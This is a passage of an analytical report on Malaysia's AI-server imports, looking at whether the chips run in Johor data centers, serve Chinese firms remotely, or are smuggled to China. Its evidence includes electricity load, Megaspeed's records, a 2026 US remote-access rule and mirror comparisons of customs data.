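Epoch AI estimates a building's IT power by counting the cooling units outside it in satellite images. Its *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus's second phase grew from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026, and projects 473 MW for October. The projection is based on the state of construction in April, when Epoch AI last looked at the site and workers were still finishing four buildings.

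The 190 MW added between the end of 2024 and January 2026 could have powered $3–5 billion of servers. One campus could therefore account for a large part of the hardware that stayed in Malaysia in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true value for its 240 MW estimate could be anywhere from 170 MW to 340 MW.

Images confirm that the buildings exist, so Johor's data centers are not mostly unbuilt plans. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* compared pictures of Johor from 2020 and 2024 and found dramatic changes to the landscape. But images of the outside can't show whether the data halls are full of servers or empty, because the rooftop cooling units look much the same either way.

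Epoch AI also estimates that Nusajaya has the computing power of 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This estimate isn't evidence that the imported chips are there, because Epoch AI calculates it from the site's IT power and assumes that the halls contain as many chips as they can run. Thermal drone images, which the group uses at some sites, could at least show whether a hall is running.

### What electricity use shows

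Electricity use is the best public evidence that machines are running, because an empty data hall uses very little power. TNB, which supplies Peninsular Malaysia, regularly tells investors the total load from its data-center customers. The figures in the table come from The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024) and *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026), and from Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026* and its report on Western operators.

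| Month | Data-center load | Maximum demand of connected sites |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 190 MW | – |
| September 2024 | 248 MW | 1,700 MW |
| March 2025 | 485 MW | – |
| June 2025 | 503 MW | – |
| September 2025 | 710 MW | 3,800 MW |
| December 2025 | about 850 MW | – |
| March 2026 | 1,054 MW | 4,500 MW |

Malaysia's data centers drew 1,054 MW in March 2026, including cooling and other overhead. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, total facility power is about 1.3 times IT power, so about 810 MW would have gone to computers. Operating IT capacity was then around 1,100 MW, including the Klang Valley, so the data centers were running at roughly three-quarters of capacity. Average consumption at those sites is typically 60–80% of capacity, so Malaysia's figure is normal for data centers full of working machines.

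The same check makes the figure of 1,500 MW for Johor in 2024 hard to believe. Computers in all of Peninsular Malaysia's data centers were drawing only about 370 MW in March 2025.

The timing in 2025 also suggests that buyers rushed servers into Malaysia before the May deadline and switched them on over the summer. Load hardly rose between March and June, then jumped by 207 MW by September. After allowing for cooling and normal utilization, that jump corresponds to about 200–265 MW of new IT power in use. The $4.7 billion of goods that Taiwan shipped in March and April would have needed 180–280 MW. Other explanations remain possible, since some of those goods were for export and some of the new load came from ordinary servers.

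Electricity also limits how many imported machines can run in Malaysia. From June 2024 to March 2026 the load grew by 864 MW, enough for about 830–1,110 MW of new IT power. Even if AI servers had used all of that power, it couldn't have run all the computers and parts Malaysia imported in 2024 and 2025.

But electricity readings don't show whether a data center is running Nvidia chips. Ten megawatts used by video-streaming servers look the same on the bill as ten megawatts used by Nvidia servers that smugglers might want but that stayed in Malaysia. The utility could make the test much more precise by comparing the electricity use of individual halls with the customs declarations of the companies that rent them.

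### What operators and inspectors can confirm

Johor's data center vacancy rate was 0.7% in the first half of 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Customers had leased nearly all the space in halls for rent, but they may not have installed their machines yet. DayOne's revenue more than tripled to $512 million in the same period, but this doesn't show that the machines are installed either, because its customers typically sign contracts of 10 to 15 years and pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. Still, few companies would pay for an empty hall for long, so low vacancy and high electricity use together are fairly good evidence that most halls are full.

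Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had also visited data centers where Megaspeed's local subsidiary was a tenant, but it described such visits as regular monitoring and said they didn't clear anyone of wrongdoing, according to Teoh. A visit proves much more if inspectors compare serial numbers with import records, because the servers in a data center may not be the ones the tenant imported. Nvidia has done its own count of the machines at Megaspeed's sites.

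### Machines waiting for power

Some of the servers that aren't drawing electricity may be in data centers that are still waiting for a grid connection. TNB used to take 36 months to connect a data center and can now do it in as little as 12, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). DayOne can deliver a hall in 8.5 to 12 months. Under the older timetable, a hall built at that speed could have sat without power for two years.

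Local grid connections in Johor seem more likely to cause delays than a shortage of generating capacity. Malaysia has enough capacity for the next two years despite the surge in demand from data centers, according to *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026). In Johor, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to account for about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035, according to *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026).

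A shortage of power could reasonably explain why servers spend a few months in a warehouse. That explanation becomes less convincing the longer they stay there, because AI chips lose value quickly and an owner who can't use them has a strong reason to sell.

### Whether announced projects overstate demand

Skeptics of the boom argue that developers reserve far more power than they will use. Figures from the utility TNB partly support this. In March 2026 its 36 completed data-center projects were drawing 23% of their maximum demand. In late 2024 TNB's management had expected the load to reach 60–70% of connected capacity, or more than 1,000 MW, by the end of 2024. Three months into 2025, it was 485 MW.

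By December 2024, applications for data-center power had exceeded 11,000 MW, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity, according to AMRO. Johor rejected around 30% of the data-center applications it received between June and October that year, mostly because the operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. Operators there must now use a minimum amount of the power they reserve. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reported concern that short commitments from some operators could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid connections.

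The skeptics are right about announcements, but developers reserve enough power for a whole campus and then open it building by building, so low use of reserved power doesn't mean that finished halls are empty. The actual load more than doubled in the year to March 2026.

The overstatement matters most for judging imports when a buyer justifies a large order with a project that has no building or power connection yet. Bankers told Teoh in November 2026 that lenders had paused about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers, and expected delays of up to six months. If the pause slows the opening of new halls in 2027 while server imports stay high, the extra machines will need another explanation, such as export orders or growing stocks.

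## Finding out who uses the installed machines

A company in Hangzhou can have exclusive use of a server in Johor, so China could be getting much of the benefit of Malaysia's imports even if every machine were still in Malaysia. To find out how much, an investigator has to trace the contracts for the machines' use, but most of the companies involved publish very little about their customers.

### From the owner of the chips to the user

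A rented chip can involve up to four parties. The chip owner buys and imports the servers, and the data center operator supplies space, power and cooling. A cloud reseller sells computing time, and the final user trains or runs AI models with it. One company, such as Google, can fill all four roles, or they can be split among companies in four different countries.

| Role | What the company knows | What outsiders can learn |
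|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Models, serial numbers, first customer | Importer's name in customs records, company accounts |
| Hall operator | Tenant's name, electricity use | Largest tenants, if the operator files for a share offering |
| Cloud reseller | The customer who pays | Very little |
| Final user | What the chips compute | Usually nothing |

Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users, as Teoh reported. A hall operator can therefore truthfully name a Malaysian company as its tenant without knowing who that company's customers are. Customs records have the same limitation. Malaysia's trade ministry told Tan (2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*) that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, imports its own servers and chips for use in rented halls. An import declaration would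 name Speedmatrix but not the company that rents its chips.

Investment statistics don't help much either, because a Singaporean investor can build for Chinese tenants, as DayOne does for ByteDance. According to Mustaffa, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, ahead of China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each.

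### One chain, from supplier to customer

Megaspeed's internal records give the most detailed public view of such a chain. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters reviewed. The $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure sales.

Speedmatrix ordered many of its servers from Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. Megaspeed had agreements for data-center space in Malaysia with YTL, Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese internet group Alibaba, was a frequent customer.

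The entries don't say which machines served which customer, but some of the quantities match:

- In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these were almost certainly 72-GPU racks. Such a rack delivers 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so 249 racks deliver 44,820 petaflops. A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement with Apex adds exactly 44,820 petaflops of capacity.
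- Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million. A $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules.

Two such matches are unlikely to be coincidences. Speedmatrix probably bought both batches to serve Alibaba's subsidiary.

Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out to about $3.4–3.5 million per unit, roughly the price of a complete rack. If Apex paid them, Alibaba was funding most of the hardware, which is more than a tenant normally does. The two entries amend the same agreement and may overlap, so adding them together could count some of the money twice.

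Reuters couldn't establish which deals the parties had carried out, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary US licenses. The records therefore show what Megaspeed planned much better than what it installed. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating a separate question, whether some of its chips also went to China.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This fits an entry in the records for 96 MW of YTL capacity over seven years. Alibaba called the newspaper's reporting, which also covered its ties to a military-linked laboratory, "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). Cheong and Liang also found a financial connection between Alibaba and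 Megaspeed (2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*).

YTL Power said it was "completely untrue" that its Johor data centers had helped transfer Nvidia GPUs to Chinese customers, according to The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026). Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026) reported that the company also said its services complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls. Both statements could be true even if Alibaba used the chips remotely, because remote use doesn't transfer GPUs and was generally lawful at the time.

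Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary agreed to buy parts for 85 racks of GB200 servers, due for installation in Bangkok in April 2025. At $2.4 million each, the racks would have cost about $200 million, a seventh of Thailand's unusual extra imports in April and May of that year.

### How much of Malaysia's capacity serves China

The most quoted figure is an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. It comes from unnamed people and has no published method. It also doesn't distinguish between AI servers and ordinary ones, or between space that Chinese companies have leased and space they have filled.

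Still, 700 MW is plausible given the known tenants. ByteDance alone has booked 838 MW from DayOne, although some of that is in Thailand and Finland, and some is in halls that may not be open yet. The two batches of servers that match Apex contracts would need about 64 MW, less than a tenth of the 700 MW. Alibaba also has its own cloud data centers in Malaysia.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
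|---|---|---|
| Half of 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market | Unnamed industry sources | Weak, but plausible in scale |
| ByteDance has booked 838 MW from DayOne | DayOne's share-offering filing | Strong on the contracts, silent on the type of server |
| Speedmatrix bought servers for Alibaba's subsidiary | Internal records seen by Reuters | Fairly strong on intent, weak on delivery |
| Nvidia's cloud partners may sell at most 49% of services to Chinese customers | A reported Nvidia policy | A ceiling, not a measurement |

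The 49% cap limits each Nvidia cloud partner's sales to Chinese customers but doesn't show how much any of them actually sells to those customers, so it doesn't confirm the first estimate. It may not cover a company like DayOne, which rents out halls rather than chips. A partner can also apply the cap only if it knows who its customers are, and a reseller in Singapore that buys computing time for a Chinese company might count as Singaporean.

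Chinese companies may also occupy half of the capacity but have much less than half of the AI chips. ByteDance needs many ordinary servers for video and shopping, while some of the other tenants may use nearly all of their power for AI. If Chinese companies occupied 700 MW and used 40% of it for AI, and other tenants occupied another 700 MW and used 60%, the Chinese share of AI capacity would be 40%. With the percentages reversed, it would be 60%. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out the actual share.

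### What was legal before 19 November 2026

For most of the import boom, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy, because renting moved no goods or software across a border and so did not count as an export. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

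The ownership test still applied to anyone who took delivery of the chips, so Chinese companies had good reason to keep someone else's name on the import declaration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now takes a harder view of these arrangements. In its November 2026 rule, it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and said exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster called the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". The dispute is probably over when a chip is "for" a Chinese company. A broad reading could cover a Malaysian company that buys racks with Alibaba's money and reserves them for Alibaba, in which case some of the machines in Johor would have been unlawful from the day they arrived.

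The older opinions make it difficult to extend that reading to ordinary cloud rental. The agency twice told the industry that cloud computing fell outside its rules, so it would struggle to punish companies for relying on that. The word "extension" also suggests that the earlier controls did not cover remote access. Arrangements where the customer pays for the hardware in advance are harder to defend, because the customer looks more like the owner.

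### What the new rule requires

The remote-access part of the rule applies to data centers everywhere, unlike the five-country license requirement issued with it. A company needs a license to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

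The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The conversion is then:

*12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip = number of chips at the threshold*

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Machines | IT power | Approximate cost |
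|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 | 95 eight-GPU servers | 1.1 MW | $19–23 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 | 42 eight-GPU servers | 0.7 MW | $11 million |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | just over four 72-GPU racks | 0.6 MW | $10 million |

This is very little power for Johor, where a single campus can have hundreds of megawatts. A start-up that rents a few dozen servers would stay below the threshold, but almost any Chinese company that rents a whole AI hall would exceed it. The 249 racks in Speedmatrix's July 2025 order would exceed it at least 60 times over.

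Splitting the servers between buildings wouldn't necessarily keep them under the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit. It is less clear how the rule treats a cloud company with many small Chinese customers. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's description suggests adding up all such customers at a site.

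The rule also covers changes of use. If a Malaysian operator imports chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, the operator or owner needs a license for the new use. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

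Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos a TikTok user sees or the products a shopper is offered, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal in Malaysia, because ByteDance and Alibaba both run large recommender systems. But both companies also develop general AI models, and the same GPUs can do either job. Checking how the GPUs are being used would require access to software logs, or at least a contract that limits what the customer may run.

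BIS should eventually learn far more from license applications about Chinese use of the machines than anyone knows now, but the applications are confidential, so the public and the Malaysian government may not learn much from them.

### Whether remote use counts as diversion

If the controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, remote use should count as diversion, because a model trained in Johor is as useful to its owner as one trained in Hangzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its new rule to keep companies from circumventing the controls through data centers in third countries. The case for counting remote use is stronger for arrangements like Apex's, because the customer seems to have paid for the machines and reserved them for years.

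One argument against counting remote use is that most of it was legal until November 2026. Another is that governments can still reach a chip in Johor, whereas a chip in China is almost impossible to recover. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on 23 November. Ten days later DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). However, a customer that is cut off keeps the models it has already trained.

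The definition of diversion can matter more than the amount of smuggling. The table shows two hypothetical cases, in which 5% or 20% of the AI servers not lawfully re-exported are smuggled to China. In both cases, Chinese companies use half of the remaining servers, and half of that use is for exempt recommender systems.

| What counts as diversion | If 5% leave illegally | If 20% leave illegally |
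|---|---|---|
| Only servers that leave the country | 5% | 20% |
| Also Chinese remote use, except recommender systems | 29% | 40% |
| Also all other Chinese remote use | 53% | 60% |

If 5% of the servers are smuggled, the headline figure could be 5% or 53%, depending on what it counts. Quadrupling the smuggled share raises the broadest figure by only seven percentage points. This is a good reason to keep smuggled machines and Chinese remote use separate. They also call for different remedies, because customs inspections can catch smuggled servers but can't reveal who logs in to the ones that stay.

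### Early effects in Malaysia

Lenders had begun to pause deals before BIS published the rule. A banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once Washington opens an investigation. YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors wondered how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. The YTL contract in Megaspeed's records is worth about $128 million a year, and the $300 million bank guarantee it requires would cover a little over two years of payments.

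Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective since the rule took effect but had not withdrawn. He expected projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, to struggle to raise funds. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also identified those projects as the most exposed. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, but the reasoning is plausible because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for Chinese clients who hadn't yet arrived.

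There are no public figures yet on canceled server orders. More rules may follow because US lawmakers want to add export controls to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

The blacklist has a more immediate effect on machines already in Malaysia. Tan reported that the government's investment agency was to advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies. If operators follow that advice, Speedmatrix will have to switch off its servers, sell them or move them elsewhere. Servers in Johor that were earning money from Chinese customers could then sit idle, which would give their owner a stronger reason to sell them to a buyer in China.

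## Comparing Malaysian and Chinese customs records

A server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear in customs records twice, as an export in Malaysia and an import in China. A smuggler has good reason to hide the export but much less reason to hide the import. Analysts can therefore look for diversion by comparing one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, a method known as mirror comparison.

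### How the comparison works

The calculation itself is one subtraction:

*trade gap = China's recorded imports from Malaysia − Malaysia's recorded exports to China*

The analyst picks the HS codes, collects both countries' records for the same months and converts the values into one currency. Dividing the value by the number of units gives an average price. It is harder to check whether something other than smuggling could have produced a gap between the two countries' records.

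Comparing the two sets of records relies on Chinese importers declaring their goods honestly. US export controls bind the seller, and a Chinese company breaks no Chinese law by importing a restricted chip. Selling one inside China is also legal, as Epoch AI noted in its smuggling estimate. An honest customs entry also lets the importer reclaim the tax it pays at the border. A Malaysian exporter who declares "Nvidia H100 servers, destination Shenzhen", however, creates a written record of breaking US rules.

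Two seizures show how exporters avoid this. In June 2026, Malaysian customs found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. An official said the papers described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. In a later case, servers were passing between two Asian countries as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If a Chinese importer correctly declares a shipment like these, China records servers, while Malaysia has recorded components or nothing at all.

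Other exporters hide very little. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used trade records to report that a Malaysian logistics firm sent two consignments toward Chengdu in February and March 2025, labeled "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". There is no GeForce H100, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming line. Consignments that both countries record don't add to the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records, even if they are illegal.

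### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI's economics team compared the two countries' customs records for the 15 months from April 2024 to June 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

The Chinese entries averaged $80,000–150,000 per unit, which Stewart (2026) described as AI server prices in *The Epoch Brief*, the group's newsletter. Stewart also wrote that the pattern "does not prove diversion", though it resembles established smuggling cases.

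Comparing only records under 8471.50, the code for complete servers, would miss GPU boards declared under other codes, such as the A100 baseboard bound for Chengdu.

Malaysia's $0.6 billion works out to $40 million a month. In 2023 Malaysia exported $463 million of computers of all kinds to China, or $39 million a month. The two figures cover different categories, so the match may be a coincidence, but Malaysia's records show little sign of growth in this trade while its computer exports to the world were rising fast. Any growth in sales to China must have gone unrecorded or been recorded under another destination.

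### Whether the gap equals 150,000 H100s

Press accounts equate the gap to about 150,000 H100 chips, which implies a fairly low price of about $21,300 per chip. Epoch AI's smuggling study uses $25,000 in its H100 cases, and at that price the gap would equal 128,000 chips. If the chips were mostly Blackwells at $34,000 each, the gap would equal about 94,000, although each would be considerably faster than an H100.

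The value per server is a bigger problem. If 150,000 H100s had arrived in eight-chip servers, there would have been 18,750 servers worth $171,000 each, which is more per server than the Chinese records show.

| Machine | Value per server | Per chip, if it holds eight |
|---|---|---|
| China's recorded server imports from Malaysia | $80,000–150,000 | $10,000–19,000 |
| The gap, converted into 150,000 H100s | $171,000 | $21,300 |
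| Servers seized in June 2026 | about $180,000 | about $23,000 |
| Eight H100s at the price in Epoch AI's cases | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| H100 servers ordered through a Malaysian broker | $400,000 | $50,000 |

The last row comes from *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, in which Liu described a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 300 servers. The price includes what brokers charge for the risk.

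Importers may have understated the value, since they owe tax on the amount they declare. The average may also combine expensive AI servers with cheap ordinary ones, or some machines may have held four GPUs instead of eight. Older A100 chips would lower the price too. If every unit held eight GPUs and the declared values were accurate, the gap would represent 170,000–320,000 chips, but most would have to be models cheaper than the H100. Converting the gap into H100s therefore gives only a rough sense of scale.

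### The H20, a lawful chip at the right price

The recorded prices fit Nvidia's H20 well, a cheaper, slower chip that US rules let the company sell to China until April 2025. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the restriction, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

An H20 is about 15% as fast as an H100 in the 8-bit arithmetic Epoch AI uses for its conversions. The total therefore implies about 1.5 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each. Eight of them would cost almost $100,000, and the rest of the server would add some more, so a complete machine would fall within the $80,000–150,000 range.

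Nearly all of the 15 months also fall within the period when H20 sales were legal, and $3.8 billion is only about a fifth of China's H20 imports. If a Malaysian factory built some of the H20 servers, China could have recorded expensive AI servers from Malaysia without anyone breaking a US rule.

But this explains only the Chinese side of the gap. A factory with a lawful H20 order had no reason to hide the export, so Malaysian customs should have recorded it too, unless the machines went to China through a third country or territory. Chinese server makers could also have assembled many of the H20 machines in China.

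Monthly figures would help show whether China's recorded imports from Malaysia were lawful H20s. H20 shipments should have collapsed after the April 2025 restriction, while smugglers had more reason to ship. If the recorded imports stayed high in May and June, lawful H20s can't explain those months.

### Goods that travel through Hong Kong

China's statistics classify imports by country of origin, usually the place where the goods last underwent substantial manufacturing. Malaysia classifies exports by the destination the exporter declares. If a server is built in Johor for a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, even though no one has made a false declaration.

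Malaysia sent 12% of its computer exports to Hong Kong in 2023. Its computer exports to all countries during the 15 months Epoch AI covered were worth perhaps $15 billion, assuming the 2024 total was midway between those of 2023 and 2025. If the 2023 shares held, Hong Kong would have received about $1.8 billion, a little over half the gap, and Singapore another $2 billion. The two trading hubs can't account for the whole gap, even though these sums are large enough to cover it, because some of the goods were disk drives or ordinary computers and many stayed in Singapore.

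A proper test would use Hong Kong's re-export statistics, which classify goods by both origin and destination. If Hong Kong recorded $2 billion of Malaysian-made servers going to mainland China, the unexplained gap would shrink by $2 billion. Adding all of Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong to its recorded exports to China would shrink the gap too much.

Finding the goods in Hong Kong wouldn't make the trade lawful, however, because US chip controls apply there as they do in mainland China. An H100 server needed a license for either. Several Chinese companies claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from Hong Kong warehouses, and at least one says it got them from Malaysia, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. These claims are sales pitches and may be exaggerated, but they make it unwise to assume that the part of the gap explained by Hong Kong is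 harmless.

The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan still counts as Taiwanese after a month in a Malaysian warehouse, so an honest Chinese importer should list it under Taiwan, and it would not add to the Malaysian gap. For $3.8 billion to appear under Malaysia, the machines must have come from Malaysian factories, or importers must have named Malaysia because the goods last shipped from there. If most importers followed the rule, investigators should examine the output of Malaysian server factories before they search the data centers.

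Likewise, a Taiwanese server in transit through an airport free zone in Kuala Lumpur widens the gap only if the Chinese declaration lists Malaysia as its origin. Traders might list the wrong origin carelessly, or deliberately to disguise the supplier. China's published totals don't show which happened, but the origin certificates behind individual declarations might.

### Codes, freight and delays

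Differences in classification alone can produce large gaps between two countries' trade records. Taiwan and the United States both publish detailed records of their server trade, which is mostly lawful, so the gap between their figures is a useful control. The gap between Malaysian and U.S. figures is also useful for this purpose.

| Trade and period | Goods | Exporter's record | Importer's record | Importer ÷ exporter |
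|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia to China, April 2024–June 2025 | Servers | $0.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 6.3 |
| Taiwan to US, July 2025 | 8471.50 only | $3.9 billion | $8.9 billion | 2.3 |
| Taiwan to US, July 2025 | Three AI-related codes | $13.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 1.0 |
| Malaysia to US, 2025 | Parts (8473) | $1.59 billion | $5.42 billion | 3.4 |
| Malaysia to US, 2025 | Computers (8471) | $4.18 billion | $1.05 billion | 0.3 |
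| Malaysia to US, 2025 | Computers and parts | $5.77 billion | $6.47 billion | 1.1 |

In both control pairs, the gaps almost disappear when the codes are combined. Within a single category, an importer can record more than three times what the exporter did, even where no one suspects a crime. If the same ratio of 3.4 applied to servers going to China, the $0.6 billion Malaysia recorded would correspond to about $2 billion in Chinese records, and $1.8 billion of the gap would remain.

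The mismatch between Malaysian and American records makes a difference in classification a less likely explanation for the gap with China. Malaysia tends to record goods as computers when American customs records them as parts. If Chinese customs also recorded them as parts, it would record fewer servers than Malaysia, but it recorded many more. Chinese officials may still classify goods differently from American ones, so the comparison with China should be rerun with computers and parts added together. A gap that remained would be much stronger evidence.

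Freight and insurance, which only the Chinese values include, explain little of the gap. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms. Even at $10 a kilogram, flying it to China would cost $1,300, around 1% of its declared value. Allowing a generous 10% for freight and insurance on all of China's imports would narrow the gap by $0.35 billion.

Shipping delays can't explain the gap either. Goods that leave Malaysia in late March may reach China in April, so a few weeks of trade enter the 15-month window at one end and leave it at the other. China recorded an average of about $250 million of these servers a month, so shifting one month's trade would barely change the result. When trade is growing, delays reduce China's total relative to Malaysia's, which would understate the gap.

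Ordinary servers built in Malaysia remain a possible explanation despite their low price, because Johor's factories also ship whole racks. A rack of 20 ordinary servers at $6,000 each would be worth $120,000, and if customs counted it as one unit, it would look like an AI server. Weight would quickly distinguish the two, since a full rack can weigh close to a ton. But Malaysia should have recorded lawful exports of racks too, so racks would explain the prices in China's records better than the exports missing from Malaysia's.

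The years before October 2022 would be the best control, because nobody then needed to hide an Nvidia server bound for China and any gap must have come from routing and classification. A ratio of six in 2021 would suggest that much of the later gap had the same causes. If the ratio was instead close to one, that would rule out most innocent explanations for the later gap, except those that depend on new factories or new products such as the H20.

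### The change after July 2025

According to press accounts, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records shrank after Malaysia tightened its rules. Malaysia's permit requirement came on 14 July 2025, two weeks after the end of the 15-month period that Epoch AI examined. If nothing else had changed, a drop in the gap right after 14 July would be good evidence of smuggling, because a permit requirement doesn't affect how the two customs offices classify goods.

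The United States also lifted its H20 restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI wrote that the American decision appeared to reduce demand for gray-market chips, so smugglers may have lost customers in the same month that Malaysia made exporting harder. If lawful H20 servers had produced part of the gap, it should have begun to shrink in the spring.

The permit rule could also have temporarily interrupted lawful trade. It took effect immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), so a company that gave its 30 days' notice on the first day might not have shipped until mid-August. Figures from September onward better reflect the rule's lasting effect.

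The explanation for a narrower gap also depends on which record changed. If Malaysia's recorded exports to China rose, traders had begun to declare goods they previously left out, but if China's recorded imports fell, either the goods had stopped coming from Malaysia or importers had started to name another origin. Smugglers who switched to Thailand would shrink the Malaysian gap without reducing the number of chips that reached China. Some smugglers kept using Malaysia, since both 2026 seizures took place about a year after the rule.

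China's restrictions make this method less reliable for later periods. Once Chinese customs officers start turning Nvidia chips away, the importer has a reason to lie as well. Both countries may then record the chips as computer parts, and the gap between their records would disappear even though the smuggling continued.

### Thailand and Vietnam

No one has published a comparable gap for Thailand or Vietnam. An analyst could repeat the comparison with Thai and Vietnamese customs data, but would need to include Hong Kong and separate servers from Thailand's disk drive exports and Vietnam's laptop exports. The four-digit heading for computers includes all of these products, so using it would hide even a billion-dollar gap.

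Thailand offers a way to test the method against a known allegation. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). According to Epoch AI, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. If those servers came through Thailand and Chinese importers declared Thailand as the origin, China's recorded imports from Thailand should exceed Thailand's recorded exports to China by roughly $510 million in the spring of 2025.

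If there is no gap, the most likely reason is that the importers named Taiwan or the United States instead. That would matter for Malaysia too, because it would mean that mirror comparisons miss most smuggling of servers built elsewhere.

The available evidence on Vietnam comes from individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found records of about 50 chip shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one AI server, and the total equals 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records and considers its figure almost certainly too low. If Vietnam and China both declared such shipments, their records would show no gap, so a small gap wouldn't rule out diversion through Vietnam.

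### The gap as a share of Malaysia's imports

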